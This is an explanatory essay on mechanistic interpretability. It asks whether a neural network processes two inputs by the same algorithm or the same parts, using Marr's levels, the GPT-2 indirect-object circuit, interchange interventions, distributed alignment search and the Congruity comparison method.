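# Same Algorithm or Same Parts: Two Ways a Neural Network Can Process Inputs Alike

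## What does it mean to say that two inputs are processed in the same way?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. No programmer writes the rules a network uses to turn an input into an output, so people learn what it does mainly by running it on examples. A language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, accepts any text, so testers can try only a tiny share of the inputs it will later receive. Anyone who relies on the model has to generalize from those tests to inputs nobody has tried.

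Often the only reason to trust a model on an untested input is its track record: it answered thousands of similar questions correctly, so it will probably answer the next one correctly too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, liken this to believing an oracle because it was right before, with no reasons that concern how it produced the prediction. Evidence about the model's mechanism could give a stronger reason. If the model processes the untested input in the same way as the tested ones, its tested behavior should carry over. This hope partly motivates mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks by their internal workings. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, list better prediction of out-of-distribution behavior as one of the field's benefits. This is behavior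 on inputs that differ systematically from those on which a model was trained or examined. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) likewise expect that mechanistic explanations could help predict what networks do across a wide range of scenarios.

"In the same way" is ambiguous. It can mean that the network runs the same algorithm on both inputs, taking the same steps on the same intermediate quantities, or that it uses the same parts to process both. In ordinary machines, either can easily be true without the other. The standard terms for distinguishing them come from the study of vision.

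### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding any information-processing machine requires describing it at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register.

The computational level covers what a machine computes and why. A cash register, for example, adds prices. Marr derived the "why" from the rules of shopping: buying nothing costs nothing, the total stays the same if you reorder the goods or split them into two piles and pay for each, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Together these rules define addition, which is why the register adds prices instead of multiplying them.

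The algorithmic level covers how the machine performs the computation, including both the representation and the procedure it uses. The number thirty-seven can be written as 37, as the binary 100101 or as XXXVII. The familiar procedure of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying works for decimal and binary numerals but not for Roman ones. The implementation level covers the physical realization, such as the gears in an old cash register, the transistors in a new one, or a child with a pencil. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) associates the algorithmic level with questions about how and the implementation level with questions about where.

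Marr regarded the levels as only loosely coupled, and adding 47 and 38 in two ways illustrates why. On paper, a pupil starts with the units: 7 and 8 make 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1. Then 4, 3 and the carried 1 make 8, giving 85. On an abacus with ten beads to a wire, she sets 7 beads on the units wire and 4 on the tens wire. Adding 8 more would overfill the units wire, so she trades ten units for one extra bead on the tens wire and leaves 5 on the units wire. She then adds three beads to the tens wire to make 8. Pencil marks and beads are physically different parts, but the algorithm is the same because both methods produce the same quantities in the same order: a units digit of 5, a carry of 1 and a tens digit of 8.

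Counting up also gives 85. The pupil starts at 47 and names the next number 38 times, going 48, 49, 50 and so on. Her intermediate quantities are a running total and the number of steps left, and she never adds 7 to 8. Column addition and counting up are therefore different algorithms for the same function. We can't tell which one she is using from the equipment alone, because she can also count up on the abacus, one bead at a time, with the same beads and wires she used for column addition.

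The algorithm affects what kind of error occurs when something goes wrong. Forgetting a carry gives 75 instead of 85, whereas a slip in counting gives 84 or 86. Marr noted that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways at the limits of their performance. He used such evidence from human subjects to rule out his first theory of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. A fault in the parts, such as a bent abacus wire, disrupts both column addition and counting up on the abacus but does not affect calculation on paper.

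### From cash registers to trained networks

He et al. show how a claim about a language model changes from level to level. On the computational level, the claim is that the model can complete sentences grammatically. On the algorithmic level, the claim is that it first locates the subject, then determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb form. On the implementation level, the claim would be that a certain set of neurons, the network's basic units, encodes whether the subject is singular or plural.

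Early applications of the levels to machine learning divided them differently. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, recommended the levels as a way to resolve debates that kept repeating the same arguments. Their first example was a deep Q-network, a system that learned to play Atari video games. Its computational level is the goal of maximizing reward, and its algorithmic level is a learning method called Q-learning. The neural network itself appears only at the implementation level, alongside other software choices. They added that all three levels can also be applied to a single component, such as the part that processes the screen image.

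Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that such descriptions concern how a network learns and don't specify what the trained network does. They also see a problem with applying the levels directly to the trained network. Without interpreting its internals, we can identify only lists of numbers as its representations and only the "forward pass" as its algorithm. The forward pass is the fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that turns any input into an output.

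If the forward pass counts as the algorithm, the model uses the same algorithm on every input, whether it succeeds or fails, so the argument from mechanism can't support any conclusion about behavior. Saying that two inputs go through the same algorithm is informative only when the algorithm is described in meaningful terms, such as subjects and verbs for grammar, or units digits and carries for addition.

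### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

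Inside each layer, attention heads move information from some token positions to others. Every head has weight matrices of its own, some of which determine the positions it draws on and some of which determine what it copies from there. Other components, the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), transform the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. If *x* is the residual stream that enters a layer and *h*₁(*x*), …, *h*₁₂(*x*) are the outputs of its heads, then the stream after the attention step is

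*x* + *h*₁(*x*) + *h*₂(*x*) + … + *h*₁₂(*x*).

Because each head contributes a separate term, a researcher can delete or exchange one of them and watch what happens downstream.

A network's weights are fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers it computes from a particular input, vary with the input. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents a property of the input, such as the positive tone of a text. A circuit is a small subgraph of the network, consisting of components and the connections between them, that reproduces most of the network's performance on a task. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines circuits more strictly, as the minimal subgraphs responsible for a task, whereas Wang and colleagues treat minimality as something to test afterwards.

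Most of the evidence about circuits comes from two interventions, ablation and activation patching. Ablation removes or neutralizes a component. The crude form sets the component's output to zero, but later components may rely on its average output as a constant, so Wang and colleagues replaced the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. This erases what varies between sentences, such as which name a head is passing on, but preserves what stays constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name. In activation patching, researchers run the network on one input but replace a component's activation with the one it had on another input. If the output changes accordingly, the component carried the information that differs between the two inputs.

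### A running example: who gets the drink?

Wang and colleagues applied these tools to a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and things. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task because GPT-2 small gets some of the prompts wrong, and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. This figure may be so much lower because Wang and colleagues checked only whether the indirect object outscored the subject.

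They attribute to the model an algorithm of three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Three main groups of attention heads carry it out. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads draw on the first "John" and write a signal that the token has occurred before, and where. At the end of the prompt, S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) pick up this signal and steer the third group, the Name Mover Heads, away from both occurrences of "John". The Name Mover Heads then draw mostly on "Mary" and copy it to the output. The heads match the steps less closely than the numbering suggests, since the Duplicate Token Heads detect a repetition and do not compile a list of names. The copying is well supported. When Wang and colleagues simulated a Name Mover Head with its attention entirely on one name,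 that name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. With all the other heads ablated, it retains 87% of the logit difference between the two names. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The two stayed similar when the removed heads were a random set or a whole group, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the whole of the original difference. The circuit therefore accounts for most of what the model does on these sentences, but some of the computation happens outside it.

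### "Same parts" within one model and between two

The claim that the same parts of a model process two inputs is informative only if it means that the output depends causally on the same heads, weights and feature directions in both cases. Taken literally, the claim is true of any two inputs to one model. For example, all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small produce an output on every sentence, using the same weights, whether or not that output affects the next token.

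In this sense, the claim can be false. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic interpretability generally assumes that an individual feature or circuit is active or functionally relevant on only a small fraction of inputs. For example, a head that copies names may be inactive on computer code.

One test is to ablate components one after another on each input and compare the lists of those that matter, though the results can mislead. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying. Judged by ablation alone, the Name Mover Heads would have seemed hardly to matter. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the amount of this self-repair varies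 from input to input. Two sentences may therefore seem to depend on different heads when they differ only in how well the rest of the network compensates for the ablation.

When we compare two separately trained networks, "same parts" can at most mean corresponding parts. Each network has its own weights, and the ninth head in the ninth layer of one has no special relation to the ninth head in the ninth layer of the other. Parts correspond when, for instance, both networks contain heads that detect duplicates and heads that copy names, connected in a similar way. "Same algorithm" means the same thing for two networks as for two inputs, but establishing it is laborious. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that comparing interpretations ordinarily requires a full interpretation of each model first. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm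 for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the dispute over whether networks learn the same solution to comparing models without distinguishing between levels of abstraction.

### Features belong to two levels

Heads and weights are clearly parts. Features are harder to classify because a feature is both a physical (or at least numerical) item in the network and a representation, and Marr placed representations on the algorithmic level, together with the procedure.

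In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) trace the trouble to the word "feature". Researchers use it sometimes for something inside the model, such as a direction in activation space, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve in an image. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle of a representation, and they call the property it represents the content. A feature's content belongs to the algorithm, since it determines which quantity a step operates on, and its vehicle belongs to the implementation.

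Suppose a network represents the position of the first "John" with one direction in sentences about stores and with another in sentences about parks. The algorithm can be the same for both, even though the parts differ, because the two directions represent the same quantity. Now suppose a single direction represents the position of the repeated name in one kind of sentence and the name itself in another. The algorithms then differ, even though they share a direction, because their steps operate on different quantities.

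This contrast between position and name occurs in the IOI circuit, where Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads send two signals to the Name Mover Heads. The token signal makes them avoid the word "John", and the position signal makes them avoid John's place in the sentence, whatever word is there. Both signals contribute, but the position signal contributes more. Either one implements "discard the name that occurs twice", so the three-step description does not distinguish between them. A finer description would count them as two ways of discarding the name.

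Claiming that a direction has a given content requires evidence, for which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosophical literature. First, the activations must carry information about the property, so that a simple classifier could read it off. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. Third, misrepresentation must be possible, so that patching in the activation from another input predictably leads the model to treat the present input as if it had the property. The second criterion guards against the common error of assuming that a network uses every property a classifier can detect. Hu and colleagues point out that networks often encode properties that their task does not need, so a classifier may detect a property on two inputs even though the network uses it on neither.

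### The four combinations

A network can process two inputs with the same algorithm, the same parts, both, or neither. The table illustrates each case with a version of the sum and a version of the IOI task.

| | Same parts | Different parts |
|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm | Column addition of two different sums on one abacus; two IOI sentences that differ only in the names, through the same heads | Column addition on paper and on an abacus; the same three steps with another head doing the copying |
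| Different algorithm | Column addition and counting up on one abacus; the same heads choosing the name by another rule | Column addition on paper and counting on fingers; an IOI sentence and a line of computer code that depends on other heads |

The backup heads are almost a real example of the upper right cell, though the comparison is between an intact and a damaged network on the same sentence. The example is also imperfect because only four of the eight heads that Wang and colleagues selected closely resemble the Name Mover Heads in their normal behavior. Two others copy both names equally, and one appears to track the subjects of clauses.

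As that case suggests, real comparisons seldom fall into just one cell. Two inputs may share twenty of twenty-six causally important heads, or share the first two steps of a procedure and differ in the last. A more serious problem is that the same evidence may fit several cells. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that multiple circuits can replicate one network's behavior, that several algorithms can match its internals under causal tests, and that a single algorithm can match different subspaces of the same network. A researcher who finds a different circuit for each input may therefore have found two of many circuits that would each work for both inputs. Finding different circuits is weak evidence of different parts unless the researcher also confirms that each circuit fails on the other input.

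### Do the two lower levels blur?

A pocket calculator's algorithm is clearly distinct from its implementation, because engineers specified the algorithm before they built the device. A neural network has only its weights and no separate specification, so we have to infer both its procedure and its representations from those weights. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recommends Marr's scheme for these models, but concedes that neural networks "blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels" and that explanations of them may have components at both levels.

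Researchers who all invoke Marr's levels of analysis disagree about where the same findings belong. Ku and colleagues place circuits and activation patching at the implementation level. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) takes roughly the same position, describing mechanistic interpretability as strongest at that level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assign only the matrix multiplications and the hardware to the implementation level, and expect explanations from mechanistic interpretability to be algorithmic. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* places what it calls an abstract algorithm at the still higher computational level.

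The number of levels was also unsettled at first. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four, including one between algorithm and hardware at which an algorithm "is committed to particular mechanisms". Hamrick and Mohamed considered restoring such a split for machine learning. A circuit of attention heads would fit this intermediate level, because it is more specific than "discard the repeated name" and more abstract than the transistors of a graphics chip.

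A description of a circuit lists components, such as head 9 in layer 9, and assigns them jobs, such as copying the remaining name. Much of the disagreement over whether circuits belong to the implementation or the algorithm goes away once these are separated. Researchers who classify circuits as implementation are thinking of the components, while those who classify them as algorithm are thinking of the jobs. Hu and colleagues draw a corresponding distinction between causal relevance and causal role. An ablation can establish that a head matters for the output, but that result is compatible with several accounts of what the head contributes. Deciding among them takes further interventions for which the accounts predict different results. Causal abstraction, a formal method for comparing a proposed algorithm with a network's internals, relies on the same separation, since it requires a statement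 of the steps and a separate statement of which parts carry out each one.

There is some evidence that the distinction between a network's algorithm and its components is real. Hu and colleagues cite two studies in which the algorithms of circuits stayed relatively consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that carried them out changed. This could not happen if algorithm and components were two names for the same level of description. However, two studies are limited evidence, and algorithms that are only "relatively consistent" may differ in ways that a more detailed description would show.

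The blurring does rule out the idea that a network runs a single correct algorithm. Williams and colleagues argue that mechanisms are nested, so that an activity at one level ("this head copies a name") is a mechanism with its own parts at the next, and that the choice of level depends on what the explanation is for. A claim that two inputs are processed in the same way therefore has to specify a level of detail. Suppose that GPT-2 small avoids the repeated name in one sentence mainly by its position and in another mainly by its token. The two sentences go through the same algorithm if we describe it as "output the name that occurs once", but not if we describe it by what the S-Inhibition Heads transmit. These descriptions lead to different predictions for a sentence in which someone moves the first "John" to another place.

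## How can one test whether two computations follow the same algorithm?

The most direct test would be to check two computations against a general definition of "the same algorithm", but Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no such definition exists. The logician Richard Shore had asked for one in 2001, though he put it among problems he considered "probably pie-in-the-sky". He wanted a precise relation that holds between two programs when they express the same algorithm, perhaps in different programming languages, and fails when they merely compute the same function.

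### Why one definition does not fit every purpose

One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. The usual modern version uses division. For 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves a remainder of 12, and dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6. Since 6 divides 12 exactly, the answer is 6. Euclid's own version was closer to repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger, so that 48 and 18 become 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6.

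It is reasonable to call these different algorithms, because the subtraction version takes more steps and doesn't require knowing how to divide. Yet mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", and they extend the name to a version that replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple. The multiple of 18 nearest to 48 is 54, so this version goes from 48 and 18 straight to 6 without producing the 12. These are three algorithms if the same algorithm must produce the same intermediate quantities, but they can count as one if sharing the same idea is enough.

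The right count depends on what the algorithm is for, as Blass and colleagues argue. A programmer who has to fit a calculation into a small memory cares whether a program stores an intermediate result or recomputes it each time, but might dismiss this as a detail on a larger machine. A mathematician who wants to extend Euclid's method from numbers to polynomials cares mostly that division leaves a remainder smaller than the divisor.

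Even with a fixed purpose, being the same algorithm may not be an equivalence relation. Blass sorts exam papers by splitting the stack into small piles, sorting each pile by inserting one paper at a time, and merging the piles in pairs. This is mergesort if each pile holds one paper and insertion sort if a single pile holds every paper, and textbooks treat these as different algorithms. Making the piles slightly larger hardly seems to change the method, but enough such changes turn mergesort into insertion sort. If each change preserved the algorithm and sameness were an equivalence relation, mergesort and insertion sort would have to be the same algorithm.

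In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Noson Yanofsky treats an algorithm as a class of programs that are essentially the same, but admits that judging which programs belong together is "really a subjective decision". The possible classifications range from treating every program as its own algorithm to treating all programs that perform the same operation as one algorithm. *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) keeps the classes but describes the earlier rule for forming them as one tentative answer.

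Even without a universal definition of "same algorithm", one can test for more than equal outputs. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used the term "strong equivalence" for systems that go from the same inputs to the same outputs by the same algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar distinction between explanations of neural networks. A behaviorally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the network, while an explanatorily faithful one also has intermediate values that closely match the network's activations at each layer. Checking this requires writing out a particular algorithm at a chosen level of detail and comparing it with the network.

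### Swapping intermediate values

Causal abstraction is a formal version of that comparison. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables and on the corresponding parts of the network have matching effects. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, describe the usual workflow, in which researchers propose an algorithm from what they know about the task and then search for the places in the network that hold its variables.

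Suppose a network adds three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. It might work from the left, first computing *s* = *a* + *b* and then *s* + *c*. It might also work from the right, first computing *t* = *b* + *c* and then *a* + *t*. Both algorithms turn (1, 2, 3) into 6 and (4, 5, 7) into 16, and they agree on every other input too, so no amount of testing on inputs and outputs can separate them. An interchange intervention can. It combines activation patching with a matching exchange in the algorithm, and it takes two inputs, a base and a source, and a site in the network, meaning a chosen set of activations:

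1. Patch the site's activations from the source, (4, 5, 7), into a run on the base, (1, 2, 3).
2. Make the same exchange in the proposed algorithm and compare the two outputs.

In the left-first algorithm, *s* changes from 3 to 9 while *c* stays at 3, so the output should be 12. In the right-first algorithm, *t* changes from 5 to 12 while *a* stays at 1, so the output should be 13. If the network outputs 12 after the swap, the site behaves as though it held *a* + *b*.

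An output of 13 is not conclusive, because a site that held *a* + *c* would also produce it (4 + 7 from the source plus 2 from the base). A second source, (5, 9, 4), distinguishes all these cases.

| What the site holds | Output with source (4, 5, 7) | Output with source (5, 9, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 17 |
| *b* + *c* | 13 | 14 |
| *a* + *c* | 13 | 11 |
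| All three numbers | 16 | 18 |

Researchers therefore repeat the swap on many pairs. For each pair *i*, let *y*ᵢ be the output of the algorithm after the exchange and *ŷ*ᵢ the output of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two agree:

IIA = (1/*N*) · (number of pairs *i* for which *ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ).

A score of 1 means that the network responded to every swap as the algorithm predicts. A score of 0.5 may be no better than chance, since random guessing would achieve it on a task with two equally common answers. The score also depends on the choice of pairs. If base and source have the same value of *s*, the algorithm predicts no change, so a site that plays no role will pass.

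The definition of causal abstraction covers every intervention the algorithm allows, but researchers usually try only values that the network produces on some actual input. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call these interventions input-restricted. This restriction keeps the test manageable and avoids forcing the network into states it would never reach by itself. It also weakens the conclusion, because the evidence covers only the kinds of input that produced those values.

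A successful swap doesn't show whether the network adds the two numbers at that site. A site that stores 4 and 5 separately, without adding them, also gives 12 when a researcher replaces its whole content. The left-first algorithm is still a correct description in that case, though a coarse one. To find out where the addition happens, a researcher has to exchange only part of the content. If replacing only the 1 with a 4 is possible and gives 9, the site holds two numbers and the network adds them later.

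One can also use interchange interventions to compare how a model processes two kinds of input. Suppose swaps for one variable succeed at the same site among sentences about stores and among sentences about parks. If swaps from a store sentence into a park sentence also succeed there, the model uses the same encoding of that variable at the same site for both kinds of sentence. This is evidence for the same algorithm and the same parts, at least for that variable. If swaps succeed only at a different site for each kind, the model uses the same algorithm for both but different parts.

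### Finding a variable that is spread over many neurons

The addition example assumed that the researcher knows where to find each variable. In a real network, a variable rarely has its own neuron. It is more often represented by a direction in activation space that involves many neurons, and those neurons also help represent other variables.

Consider a site with two neurons. Suppose the network stores *a* + *b* along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and *c* along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), and that later layers add the two stored quantities. On the base input, *a* + *b* and *c* are both 3, so the activations are

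3 · (0.6, 0.8) + 3 · (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.6, 4.2).

For the source (4, 5, 7), the quantities are 9 and 7, and the activations are (−0.2, 11.4). Copying only the first neuron from the source gives an output of about 5.9, and copying only the second gives about 16.1. Neither is the expected 12, so a researcher who swaps neurons one by one would conclude that the network does not compute *a* + *b*. Swapping only the component along (0.6, 0.8) gives 9 · (0.6, 0.8) + 3 · (−0.8, 0.6) = (3, 9), from which the later layers compute 12.

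Distributed alignment search, or DAS, which Atticus Geiger and co-workers proposed, finds such directions automatically. Let *u* be the activation vector at the site on the base input and *v* the vector on the source input. Let *Q* be a matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length one. Multiplying a vector by *Q*ᵀ*Q* keeps only the part that lies along those directions, so the vector

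*w* = (*I* − *Q*ᵀ*Q*) *u* + *Q*ᵀ*Q* *v*

combines the source's content along the chosen directions with the base's content everywhere else. In the example, *Q* has the single row (0.6, 0.8), and *w* is (3, 9).

DAS starts with arbitrary directions and improves them by gradient descent, the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains networks. For each pair *i*, the network runs on the base input with *w* at the site and assigns a probability *p*ᵢ to the answer that the algorithm predicts. The search minimizes

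ℓ(*Q*) = −(1/*N*) · (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_N),

which is small when the network gives the predicted answers high probability. The network's own weights stay as they are. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that the search did not use. According to Huang and colleagues, who also use the variables it finds to predict whether a model will answer correctly, DAS achieves the highest accuracy on benchmarks for locating variables.

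DAS searches for the directions that make the algorithm fit, so a high score is weaker evidence than it would be for a site chosen in advance. The more freedom the search has, the more easily it will find a fit that has little to do with how the network works.

### Comparing two models without naming the algorithm

Causal abstraction also requires a candidate algorithm, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one down. Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva avoid this requirement in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They call an algorithm at a fixed level of detail an "interpretation" and any network that fits it an "implementation". They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

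Nobody can list every implementation, so their procedure, Congruity, samples some. It first identifies components of a model that do not affect its performance on the task. Altering those components yields a slightly different network that should still use the same algorithm. Each round of the procedure draws two such variants of the first model and two of the second. It then makes two comparisons:

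1. Are the activations of a variant of model 1 at least as close to those of its sibling as to those of a variant of model 2?
2. Are the activations of a variant of model 2 at least as close to those of its sibling as to those of a variant of model 1?

"Close" means that a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other with little error, in both directions. If *k* is the number of times the answer is yes over *n* rounds, the score is

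Congruity = 1 − |*k*/*n* − 1|.

If the two models share an algorithm, a sibling should be closer than a variant of the other model only about half the time, which puts *k* near *n* and the score near 1. If the algorithms differ, the sibling should nearly always be closer. Over 20 rounds, the score is 0 if the sibling is closer in all 40 comparisons.

To check that the score tracks algorithms, Sun and Toneva built networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four begin by sorting the list, and one of these then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, for instance by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checking whether any two counts are equal. They turned each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 variants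 of it, with two to six layers and different weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average within the group of sorting algorithms was 0.43, against 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms. If the 0.43 includes each sorting algorithm paired with itself, as the description suggests, the average for two different ones was lower. An intermediate score makes sense, because all four sort the list first and then use it differently. Congruity therefore measures degrees of similarity, and somebody still has to decide how high a score counts as "the same", as with the chain from mergesort to insertion sort.

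Sun and Toneva then applied Congruity to the IOI task in two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, with 85 million to about 2.9 billion parameters. They made ten variants of each model and compared activations on 200 sentences. The average score was 0.13 between models from different families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. On this evidence, a researcher could study a small Pythia model and expect the conclusions to apply to a Pythia model many times larger.

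This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with known algorithms. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in other ways besides how they solve the IOI task, and those differences could also make their activations less alike. The ground truth is also less certain, since it comes from earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, and different circuits can implement the same algorithm. Pythia-160M also scored higher than expected with GPT-2 medium, as did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that similar name-copying heads might be the reason, but they do not settle the question.

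They also used the method within a single model, comparing how GPT-2 predicts the next token in ordinary text with how it names a word's part of speech after seeing a few examples. The score was 0.48 over all tokens. It was no different for articles and prepositions, but clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend more on grammar than on meaning. The result is plausible, but nobody knows the true algorithms in this case.

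Nobody has to name the algorithm, but we still have to specify the level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that if descriptions at any level are allowed, any two networks with the same outputs on a task count as equivalent, so having the same algorithm would mean only having the same behavior. The proof describes each network as a single step from input to output, and the two descriptions are identical because the outputs agree. In the addition example, left-first and right-first networks both fit the description "add the three numbers".

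In Congruity, the researcher sets the level indirectly by choosing which changes to a model count as preserving its algorithm. Sun and Toneva also prove upper and lower bounds relating the similarity of activations to the equivalence of interpretations. The upper bound loosens as the description gets vaguer. Very different networks can implement the same vague description, so similar activations are poor evidence that two vague descriptions agree.

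### Several algorithms can fit one network

An invented network for the addition task shows how causal tests can confirm several algorithms at once, as Maxime Méloux and colleagues found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Suppose its hidden layer holds three quantities, *s* = *a* + *b*, *t* = *b* + *c* and a copy of *b*, and its output is

*s* + *t* − *b*.

This equals *a* + *b* + *c*, so the network always answers correctly. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), swapping *s* gives 9 + 5 − 2 = 12, as the left-first algorithm predicts. Swapping *t* gives 3 + 12 − 2 = 13, as the right-first algorithm predicts. The same holds for every other pair of inputs, so both algorithms reach an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, the left-first algorithm at *s* and the right-first algorithm at *t*.

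More interventions can help, such as swapping *s* and *t* together. This gives 9 + 12 − 2 = 19, which neither algorithm can predict because neither contains both variables. A more detailed algorithm with all three hidden quantities predicts it correctly. Each simpler algorithm partially describes the detailed one and correctly predicts the swaps it covers. A researcher who tested only the left-first algorithm would therefore get a perfect score and no evidence that the network also computes *b* + *c*.

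Sun and Toneva respond to this ambiguity by comparing the sets of all implementations of each algorithm. The invented network implements both simple algorithms, so the two sets overlap, but they are not equal. A network that holds only *a* + *b* and *c* at its hidden layer implements the left-first algorithm but fails the swap for *b* + *c*, so the two algorithms are distinct. This settles in principle how to compare algorithms, but in practice Congruity covers only the variants that its alterations produce, which may be a small and unrepresentative part of each set.

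The ambiguity is sometimes harmless for predicting behavior. As long as the invented network's hidden quantities are correct, both simple algorithms predict the same output on every input. Their predictions differ when a hidden quantity is wrong. An error in *t* changes the network's output, and someone who had confirmed only the left-first algorithm would not know to look for that error.

### With flexible enough maps, almost any algorithm fits

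DAS looks for variables along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require variables to be stored that way. A network could store a variable nonlinearly, and DAS would then miss it. A search that allows nonlinear maps could find it, but Sutter and colleagues prove that if the maps are unrestricted, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, which makes the test meaningless.

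The theorem has five conditions. It must be possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as it is for texts. Every layer must give different activations for different inputs, so that no information about the input is lost. For every layer and each possible output, some setting of that layer's activations must lead to that output. The network must have enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues consider all five conditions realistic for language models, though they acknowledge that the conditions on activations can fail in some networks.

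Two of the conditions matter most. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the proposed algorithm would compute for that input and treat the result as a variable stored in the network. If every output can be produced by some set of activations, the map can translate a swapped variable back into activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The map then carries out the algorithm's steps, and the network only has to supply different activations for each input.

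The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether one could be learned. Their IOI experiment used an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. "John and Mary … John gave a drink to" has the order ABAB, so the answer is the second name, "Mary". Replacing the variable's value with the value from an ABBA sentence should change the answer to "John". The researchers looked for this variable in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, before, during and after training.

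A nonlinear map aligned the algorithm with 100% accuracy to randomly weighted models of every size, although these models had learned nothing and could not do the task. After training, the two smallest models still failed at the task, but the map aligned the algorithm with them too, though less accurately than before training. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy followed the model's performance fairly closely.

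A smaller network gave a similar result. It took four groups of numbers and had to decide whether "the first two groups are equal" and "the last two groups are equal" were both true or both false. With linear maps, the two equalities were easy to find in the early layers and much harder in the third. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all layers, and it exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights. The conclusion that the network computes the equalities early on therefore depends on using linear maps.

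The maps failed on one algorithm, which copies the first group of numbers and computes the answer from the copy and the other groups in a single step. All the maps scored about 50%, no better than chance. Further experiments suggested that the information was present but the nonlinear map was too small to use it. So in practice, the claim that any algorithm fits is limited by how large a map researchers can train.

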